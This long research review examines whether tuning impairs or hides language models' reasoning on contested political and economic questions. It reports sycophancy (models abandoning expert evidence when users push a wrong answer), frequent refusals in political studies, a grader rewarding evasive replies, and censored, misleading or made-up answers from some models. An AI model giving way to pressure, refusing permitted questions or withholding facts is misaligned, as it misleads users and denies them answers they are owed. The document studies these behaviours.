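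A model might even recall the paper itself. Lee and colleagues found that closed models could recall the source paper's bibliographic details for 22.7% of items and open models for 0.6%, but recalling them was not robustly associated with answering correctly. On a related prediction task, closed models were 4.7 points less accurate on papers published after their training data ended than on earlier papers, while open models were 1.0 point more accurate. Memory of particular papers therefore probably explains little of the overall score. However, these checks covered the whole benchmark, and training data may include more about the papers behind well-known political disputes.

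A low score on contested items is weak evidence of bad reasoning. The difference in scores between the two sides' items is more informative, because both come from the same contested set.

### The lean towards intervention

The 20 models were on average 10.5 points more accurate when the result fitted the pro-government view. The gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open models. By topic, the average gap was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and welfare and redistribution (14.7), and almost absent in trade (1.0).

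Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on pro-government results. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were more accurate on pro-market results by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. With this many items, the standard error of one model's gap is about three points, so these three may not lean either way. Models from the same developer also differed, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was 12.8 points more accurate on pro-government results.

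Lee and colleagues tested whether the pro-market results were just harder to predict, and found that most of the gap remained after they controlled for difficulty. They had GPT-5 mini rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, then matched pro-government and pro-market results one to one within each subfield and difficulty level, which left 352 on each side. The average gap fell from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still showed it.

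The matching depends on the accuracy of GPT-5 mini's difficulty ratings. GPT-5 mini was also one of the 20 models tested, with a gap of 9.7 points, and it was given the correct sign for each item it rated. If it tends not to predict pro-market results, it may have rated them as harder for that reason, and the matching would then have removed some of the lean along with the difficulty. If its ratings didn't capture what made an item hard, the matching removed too little of the difference in difficulty.

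Because models predict increases better than decreases, a separate check adjusted for the sign of the result, along with the model, subfield and difficulty. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high for pro-government results. Rewording the prompt in five ways did not remove the gap either.

The researchers also looked at which way the models went wrong. They calculated

$$B=100\times\frac{E_{\text{gov}}-E_{\text{mkt}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

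where *E*_gov and *E*_mkt are the numbers of errors that matched the pro-government and pro-market expectations, and *E*_total is the number of all errors in the directional subset. The average was +2.3 for closed models and +7.3 for open ones, which looks small. But zero is not the neutral point. A wrong answer can match the pro-government expectation only when the true result does not, and there were fewer such items. A model that got 30% of each kind wrong, always by choosing the other side's expectation, would make 111 pro-government errors and 152 pro-market ones, for a score of about −16. The published averages therefore understate the lean. After matching gave each side the same number of items, the number of models with a positive score rose from 15 to 18.

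It is less clear that the lean is a fault in reasoning. Of the published results, 57.7% supported the pro-government side and 42.3% the pro-market side. Among the models' predictions that matched either side's expectation, 59.5% were pro-government, which is close to the true share. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the pro-government result 60% of the time on the rest would get 80% of the pro-government results right and 70% of the pro-market ones. This ten-point gap would arise even though the model guesses pro-government results at close to their true rate. Matching items on difficulty does not remove this effect, because selecting items does not change the model's guesses.

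A sensible forecaster would rely on the usual result when the evidence is unclear, but that doesn't help a user whose case is an exception. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may also be skewed, because researchers choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to publish.

### Before and after tuning

Lee and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how much more accurate each version was on pro-government results than on pro-market ones.

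| Model | Version | Contested | Not contested | Pro-government advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 44.3 | 53.7 | +11.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Tuned | 52.2 | 69.3 | +16.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 46.3 | 55.7 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tuned | 57.5 | 71.6 | +20.3 |

Tuning made both models more accurate on both kinds of effect, which counts against any simple claim that it damages reasoning about politics. But a selective loss could also appear as a smaller gain on contested effects, and both models showed this pattern. Qwen3-14B gained 7.9 points on contested effects and 15.6 on the others, a shortfall of 7.7 points. For Qwen3-8B the shortfall was 4.7 points. Each shortfall has a standard error of a little over two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger one but could explain the smaller.

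This result is the closest match in the economic evidence to the critics' pattern, but it could have a cause other than politics. If tuning makes a model more likely to predict an increase or a decrease, the model will miss more null and mixed results. The contested set may contain more of those results, which would make its score rise less. The tuned Qwen models got only about 10% of the 178 "neither" items right, but there are no separate figures for the base versions, so this explanation is untested.

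The pro-government advantage was already large in the base models, so pretraining probably supplied much of it. The advantage was 4.9 points larger after tuning in one model and 10.4 points larger in the other. Tuning may have strengthened the models' lean on economic questions. But as with moral questions, the base models' answers may have been noisier, in which case the gap could widen without any change in the lean itself.

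Tuning also improved another kind of reasoning about economic evidence. In the original benchmark study, Lee and colleagues gave models a finding from a related study with its sign falsified and asked them to predict the result in a new setting. On average, the tuned versions of the same two Qwen models were 20 points more accurate than the base versions and agreed with the false sign 30.5 points less often. These questions required a model to judge whether a finding from one place applies in another, though they were not specifically political.

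Post-training has a clearer effect on whether a model takes a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of three models on political stances, using posts by politicians. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

The paper also measures how consistently each model took the same stance across different prompts. After tuning, consistency fell from 60.8% to 49.5% for Gemma and from 56.5% to 54.2% for Qwen. When neutral and unsure answers were excluded, however, Qwen's consistency rose from 63.0% to 70.3%. Llama became more consistent with or without those answers. A tuned model can therefore look less consistent partly because it sometimes declines to take a side. That fits suppression better than impairment, although a model can take a consistent stance and still support it with a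 bad argument.

### Using evidence when the user objects

A model that predicts an economic result has to rely on its memory and general expectations. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, instead put the evidence in the prompt. They used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a climate science report that Congress requires. Expert authors had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and 19 tuned models had to choose the level the experts had assigned.

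The models saw the claim alone, with a summary of the evidence, with that summary and a description of the research gaps, or with all of these and the authors' explanation of their confidence. In some conditions the user also pressed for a wrong level by stating a belief, doubting the right answer or citing other researchers.

More evidence usually helped when the user was neutral, but results varied widely when the user applied pressure. Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time with the claim alone and a neutral user, but only 4.3% when the user cited other researchers. The table shows four models' accuracy under that kind of pressure, in percent.

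| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps | With explanation of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

For Gemma and Llama, the evidence summary made matters worse, and the list of research gaps made them worse still. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a statement of uncertainty on its own gives a model more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. That would be a failure of reasoning, because every assessment has gaps and the experts had already allowed for them.

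The results in the last column may be the most worrying. The explanation in the prompt normally uses the standard terms for confidence, so it more or less contained the answer. Gemma and Llama still got about half of the claims wrong, and difficulty with climate science can't explain many of those errors.

Obedience might explain these ratings, since a model could understand the evidence and still treat the user's message as an instruction. The message in these conditions ended with "Please rate it accordingly", and the model could reply only with a letter, so it couldn't give the rating the user wanted while noting that the evidence pointed elsewhere.

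A model can resist pressure without judging claims well. Given only the claim, the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% whether the user was neutral or cited other researchers. The right answer was "high" for 53.9% of the claims, so the model may have answered "high" almost every time. *BeliefScope* (2026) measures responses to evidence and responses to pressure separately, and finds that they do not change together. To test whether a model reasons well from evidence, researchers therefore have to vary the evidence as well as the pressure.

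Koneru and colleagues show that sycophancy can override evidence on a politically charged subject. They didn't test any base models. They also didn't test a neutral subject, so the same models might be just as sycophantic on one.

### Reasoning in character

People often judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in models told to adopt an identity. The study tested eight models with eight personas based on political and demographic attributes, using two tasks from research on people.

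On one task, distinguishing true headlines from false ones, models were up to 9% worse with a persona than without one. On the other, interpreting numerical evidence on gun control, models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to be correct when the right conclusion suited that persona's politics than when it didn't. An increase of that size would, for example, raise accuracy from 40% to 76%. Prompts designed to reduce the bias mostly failed.

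The experiment shows that the same model can use the same kind of evidence well or badly depending on the role it is playing. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so the poor answers don't mean it had lost the ability to use the evidence well. A model that reasons like a biased partisan may also be following instructions, since that is a fair reading of being told to act as one. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, but the result would matter if tuning had given the assistant a political identity.

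In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested for motivated reasoning in LLMs that had not been given personas. They call these models "base LLMs", but the ten they tested included GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are all tuned assistants. The study therefore doesn't show how models reason before fine-tuning.

Researchers repeated four studies that originally involved 8,558 people. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law and gave their opinion of it. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards, which pushed them towards their party's position. Others expected to have to justify their opinion, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The other studies varied factors such as party endorsements, political polarisation and the strength of the arguments.

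The models mostly did not react as people had. Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by average support for the policy, once for people and once for each model. They then compared each model's ranking with the people's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. No model's ranking had a strong positive correlation with the people's, and some correlations were slightly negative.

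Failing to copy a human bias is not a defect in reasoning, so another of their results is more relevant. In two of the studies, participants also rated the arguments for and against the policy, and a reasoner who found the arguments in favour stronger should generally have supported the policy more. Among people, the rank correlation (tau) between argument ratings and support was 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. For o3-mini, the most consistent model across both, it was 0.67 and 0.66, and for GPT-4o mini it was 0.53 and 0.39. The models' opinions thus followed their own assessment of the arguments less closely than people's did. That might be a weakness in reasoning about politics, or the models might have given such similar opinions in every condition that small random differences determined the ranking. The studies included no non-political policy for comparison.

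Many models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers to include in all four studies, and four of the five reasoning models fell short in at least two. How often models answered depended on the content of the prompt, such as which technology it described or whether it mentioned party polarisation. Because of these refusals and the rise in neutral answers after tuning, tests of political reasoning may leave out the questions on which a model is most cautious, or count them as errors.

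### How developers test for political bias

Developers' own published tests mostly measure how a model talks about politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

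Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask the model to argue for a policy and then, separately, to argue against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, and counts refusals and acknowledgements of the other side. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

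Anthropic's grader compares the strength of the evidence in the two replies, so the test covers more than tone. But two equally poor arguments can still score well. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, as it does on whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, a model can make the two cases look equally strong only by misrepresenting the evidence. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by requiring balance only on questions with several legitimate viewpoints, although someone has to decide which questions those are.

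Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them appeared helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

These tests could easily miss the errors found in the economic study. If a model wrongly predicts that a minimum wage rise left employment unchanged, and its answer reads as a calm summary of the research, there is no slur, refusal or personal opinion to mark down. In that study, GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models OpenAI tested, was 10.2 points more accurate on pro-government results than on pro-market ones.

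Anthropic also trains its models to be even-handed. In what it calls character training, reinforcement learning rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024. Rewarding this trait targets political subjects specifically, as the critics' mechanism requires. The reward might teach a model to withhold a sound inference because the conclusion sounds partisan, or only to leave out unrequested opinions. In the economic study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed little or no lean, but they were still 13.2 and 11.5 points less accurate on contested effects than on uncontested ones.

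## Do errors in reasoning come from fine-tuning or from pretraining?

Pretraining and fine-tuning both contribute to errors in reasoning. In the most informative experiment, which biases a tuned model showed depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. That experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on problems drawn mostly from business management, so it is only indirect evidence about preference training and disputed subjects. Other work found that fine-tuning can make a bias much larger.

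### Belief bias

Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives two examples. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid because many things that need water are not flowers, although its conclusion is true. A reasoner with belief bias tends to reject the first argument and accept the second.

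People with different political opinions find different conclusions believable. A supporter of the death penalty may reject a valid argument that it does not deter murder, and an opponent may accept an invalid argument for the same conclusion. If preference training taught a model with belief bias to find its raters' opinions more believable, the model would reason worse about politics even if its logical skill had not changed. There appears to be no direct test of this, but researchers have measured belief bias on ordinary topics before and after tuning.

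Believability already affects how base models judge validity. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and models syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like those above. A later revision covers three base models (Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2) and two instruction-tuned ones (Flan-PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-3.5). All five judged validity more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The tuned models did not differ consistently from the base models in accuracy or in how much the content affected them.

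Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins of belief bias in language models. Models may copy reasoning errors that people make in writing, or they may learn that believable statements are more common than unbelievable ones, which helps them predict text. In the second case, the bias could develop even if every author in the training data reasoned perfectly.

### Current models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 more recent models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions. Some versions reversed the premises or used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted, and 12 of the 14 showed a gap in this direction. The gap was below two points for four of the most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

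The average gap of 10.8 points probably exaggerates belief bias. The researchers counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, and their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items are invalid arguments, while 58 of the 78 "conflicting" items are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, and so appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, 46.9 points, but it labelled only 16% of the valid arguments correctly. Judging from the published accuracy figures, a general tendency to favour one answer, "valid" or "invalid", would account for about seven of the 10.8 points.

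All 14 models had been through post-training, so models can be extensively tuned and still reason nearly perfectly on the syllogisms. Models that users ranked higher on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also did better on the syllogisms. That counts against a simple trade-off between pleasing people and reasoning well, although a more capable model would probably do better at both. The study didn't compare the models with their base versions, so it can't show what tuning added or removed.

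Models do less well when they have to revise a belief. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models gave too little weight to new evidence that conflicted with an earlier conclusion, and found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type.

### Larger biases after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared older base models with their tuned versions. Besides belief bias, they tested two biases in choices:

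- **The certainty effect.** People often prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice only multiplies both probabilities by four, so switching is inconsistent under standard decision theory.
- **The decoy effect.** A buyer choosing between a cheap phone and a better, dearer one may switch to the dearer phone when the shop adds a third that is worse than it in every respect. Nobody should want the third phone, so its presence should not matter.

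The bias score is the share of answers that choose a target option in the version designed to cause the bias, minus the share in a neutral version. For example, if a model accepts 90% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 70% of valid arguments whose conclusions use invented words, its score is 0.20. For invalid arguments, the paper defines the score as how much more often the model rejects unbelievable conclusions than neutral ones, although some of its discussion seems to be based on a different comparison.

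| Model | Tuning | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Certainty | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, dearer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | None | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
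| Mistral | None | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

Every tuned model showed stronger belief bias and a stronger certainty effect than its base version, but results for the decoy effect were mixed. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, so these two biases can grow without preference training.

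DaVinci-003 is the only model in the table with preference training. Its certainty score was nearly three times that of DaVinci-002, but its belief scores were only slightly higher. The comparison suggests that RLHF affected choices between gambles much more than judgements of logic. This is uncertain because OpenAI had not published how it trained the two models, and they may have differed in other ways. The paper also tested GPT-4, which had RLHF, but its base version was not available for comparison.

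Bias rose with accuracy across the three GPT-3 models. As with the moral dilemmas, the base model may have looked unbiased partly because its answers were close to random. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 84%, and had lower belief scores than either tuned GPT-3 model.

The answer format also mattered. When the researchers showed the base version of Mistral a few unrelated questions with answers, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to about 0.31, close to Mistral-Instruct's 0.29, so the base model evidently had the tendency already. Scores for the other base models stayed low, so an unfamiliar format does not explain the whole difference.

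The near-zero belief scores of these base models conflict with the earlier evidence. One reason may be the measure itself. Lampinen and colleagues found that Chinchilla tended to call arguments with invented words valid, whether or not they were. If a model accepts all arguments with invented words and all valid arguments with believable conclusions, it scores zero on valid arguments, no matter how many valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions it rejects. This can't explain the low scores on invalid arguments, where the base models may have been too weak to do the task.

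### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the base model's effect on a bias from the fine-tuning data's effect by swapping the data between models, a method they call cross-tuning. Comparing a model before and after tuning cannot show which effect is larger.

They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the original tuning of these models had moved some biases in opposite directions. On valid arguments, OLMo's belief score fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. On invalid arguments, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. A habit of answering "invalid" to arguments about real things would produce both of OLMo's changes, so those changes may not reflect belief bias.

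OLMo was originally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned both models on both datasets and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 tuned models. The seeds control chance features of training, such as the order of the examples.

They then scored each model on 32 biases. Thirty of these, including anchoring (being drawn towards a number in the question) and stereotyping, came from a benchmark of management decisions. The other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. The 32 scores place each model at a point in 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together.

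If the base model determines the biases, models with the same base should form a group, and if the data determine them, models with the same data should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance to the other models in its group and *b* is the average distance to those in the other group. The average of *s* over all the models is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

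The table gives this average for several groupings. K-means is an algorithm that groups the models without using information about their training. The middle column uses about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of the 32 overall scores.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Same fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
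| Same base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. The last column shows the same pattern in six models that other groups had tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly shapes the biases, but this is somewhat stronger than these figures support. A silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. On the 32 biases, two models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than two with the same base, and two models with different fine-tuning data were 4% further apart than two with the same data. The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but much of the variation had other causes. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the effect of the base model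 may not come from its pretraining text.

The belief scores on valid arguments show the influence of the base more clearly. The last two columns give averages over three seeds.

| Base model | Before tuning | Original tuned version | Retuned on its own data | Tuned on the other model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

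All six OLMo versions had negative scores and all six T5 versions had positive ones, whichever data they learned from. If the data had determined the sign, swapping the data between the models should have reversed it.

When the researchers retuned T5 on its own data, its score reached only 0.10, compared with the original 0.50. They had used a small sample of Flan and a low-rank method, which trains a limited set of added weights instead of the whole network. The gap suggests that the amount or method of fine-tuning can strongly affect how large a bias becomes.

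Random seeds also had a considerable effect on some scores. When OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2 with three different seeds, its score for status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, while its accuracy on MMLU stayed at 45–46%. That bias is an extreme case, since bias scores varied only slightly more on average than scores on MMLU subjects. But researchers who train a model only once could find a change in biased reasoning alongside stable knowledge, and mistake chance for the pattern the critics describe.

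### A tendency that tuning makes stronger

*Instructed to Bias* shows that tuned models often have larger biases than their base versions, and cross-tuning shows that the same data can affect two base models differently. Both results make sense if pretraining supplies a tendency and tuning strengthens it or makes it visible. Mistral's behavior on the gambles fits this explanation particularly well, because a few examples brought out the bias without changing the weights.

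A bias can also depend on the base model even when that model's measured answers don't show it. OLMo and T5 both had belief scores near zero before tuning, and the difference between them after tuning depended on which base model was used. Itzhak and colleagues call this hidden tendency a latent bias, but they inferred it from the tuned models and did not observe it inside the base models. The chatbot training that seemed to introduce moral biases into Llama 3.1 might therefore have had a different effect on another base model.

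The limits of the cross-tuning experiment matter as much to the critics' claim as its result does. The experiment used only SFT, and preference training might change a model's biases either more or less than SFT does. The models were old by current standards, and the scenarios were mostly management problems, such as how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. A base model's influence on those decisions may be weak evidence of how raters' opinions affect its reasoning about abortion.

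### Biases after preference training

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) isolated the preference stage by testing Olmo 3 7B after each stage of training (pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR). They used 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and called a model biased on a request if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then placed each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model still gave the same answer.

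After SFT, the model chose the monarch butterfly every time, and in 93% of the everyday situations, which the researchers call a deep bias. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of attempts but in only 13% of the situations, which makes that bias shallow.

| Stage | Biased requests | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| SFT | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
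| DPO | 46.2% | – | – |
| RLVR | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

DPO added 10.4 percentage points to the share of biased requests. Across all of post-training, shallow biases accounted for nearly all of the increase. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the more stable tendencies, while tuning has more effect on answers to a particular wording. But repeatedly choosing the monarch is not an error in reasoning, and the study does not show that invalid arguments follow the same pattern.

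Recent tuned models can also have biases opposite to people's. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on six biases from the same management benchmark. Only anchoring appeared in the human direction. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model. But with five test items per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same option as a gain or a loss. Imitation of human text doesn't easily explain a reversed bias. Post-training may have overcorrected a human-like bias, but the study didn't test this because it included no base models.

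The nearest equivalent of cross-tuning with preference data comes from Christian and colleagues, who found that reward models keep some of their base model's values. Across ten existing reward models, Llama versions favoured words about achievement, such as "success", and Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "friends", so the difference went beyond "Love" and "Freedom". Cross-tuning language models on preference data could show whether a base model's habits of reasoning also survive preference training, which remains untested.

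## Is the ability lost, or only kept out of the answer?

Tuned models often hold information that their usual answers leave out. Researchers have shown this for ordinary facts and for facts that a government wants withheld, and there is weaker evidence that a model's partisan leanings also survive tuning. The ability to reason from premises on a disputed subject matters most to the critics' claim, but there appears to be no equivalent test of it.

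### How to tell the difference

Suppose a model accepted the argument from murder rates as valid before tuning, but now says that deterrence is a complex issue. To find out whether tuning suppressed the ability or impaired it, a tester might offer "valid" and "invalid" as options, let the model write out its reasoning first, or put a few solved questions on other subjects in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, the ability was only suppressed.

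The tester also has to try the same variations on the model from before preference training. Suppose the earlier model got 80% of such items right in its usual answers and the tuned model got 50%, while in the new format they get 90% and 75%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 15, so only half of the loss was suppression that the new format could undo. Comparing the tuned model's 75% with the earlier model's 80% would wrongly suggest that the tuned model had recovered nearly everything.

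If a model recalls more facts when it can think first, that is fairly good evidence that it already had the knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Between 10% and 20% of all the facts tested were accessible only through thinking. An improvement in reasoning is harder to interpret, because writing out the steps lets the model do more computation than it can when answering directly. Showing the model solved examples raises a similar problem, since examples of valid arguments might teach the skill that the tester is trying to detect.

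If the ability doesn't return, the tester may not have found the right way to ask, so researchers also look inside the network. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

Probes can succeed too easily for their accuracy to mean much. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to tell 24 questions about politically sensitive subjects in China from 24 matched controls. The probes were 100% accurate in all nine models, at every layer tested. But in the model used for the checks, probes were just as accurate at telling food from technology, and even at reproducing randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of activations for each, some combination of activations will nearly always fit the labels.

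A better test is to try the probe on a topic left out of its training. When Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth, their accuracy was 94–100% in eight models. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, the chance level, on prompts they were not trained on.

### Facts that stay in place

Post-training seems to leave simple facts in the same places in the network. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its activations. Then they gave it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the true statement. If a replacement shifted the model's answer from "false" towards "true", that position in the network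 helped to represent the fact.

This produced a map of influential positions for each version. For Llama, the correlation between the base model's map and the tuned model's was between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. A version trained only with SFT gave almost the same result, so two different kinds of post-training left the map nearly unchanged. However, the SFT version came from the Tülu 3 project, not from an intermediate stage of Meta's own tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Meta's preference training.

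Transplanting activations from a base model into its tuned version almost always had the expected effect, but transplanting them in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after tuning, and that tuning adds new ones.

They then looked for the direction in the network's activations that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama, a probe trained on the base model was about as accurate on the tuned model's activations as one trained on the tuned model itself, with differences of less than four points. But the direction associated with refusing a request had changed a great deal. One would expect both results if tuning had suppressed the ability rather than removed it. However, the test statements were undisputed and required no chain of reasoning. They concerned matters such as which country a city is in,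 which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means in English.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

A model can retain a fact without ever giving it in an answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which record label a musician is signed to and which company makes a product. For each question they collected 1,000 of the model's answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. Their measure of knowledge is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher.

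One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and a probe on the model's activations did so in all eight.

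On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Repeated failure to answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact, or presumably a skill.

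This does not show that tuning hid the facts. Gekhman and colleagues did not test base models, which may have the same gap. Raters also have no obvious reason to mark down an answer that names the correct maker of a bus, so much of this hidden knowledge probably reflects ordinary difficulty in retrieval. To blame preference training, a researcher would have to show that the gap grew during that stage, and that it grew more on disputed subjects.

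### Facts withheld for political reasons

Some models withhold facts specifically on disputed subjects. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models developed in China and five developed in the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. When prompted in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time and the American models 0% to 2.8%.

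Some of the Chinese models' answers were also completely wrong, about 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6–10% for the American models. Pan and Xu describe three patterns in the wrong answers. Some disputed the premise of the question. Others left out the essential point. For example, one answer about internet censorship said only that the government manages the internet according to law. Others were made up, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

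A model might give such answers because decades of censorship have removed many of the facts from Chinese text, so it never learned them. Pan and Xu found some support for this, since models refused more often when prompted in Chinese than in English. But that gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, and the two groups were closer on 30 less sensitive questions. They caution that the study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the differences.

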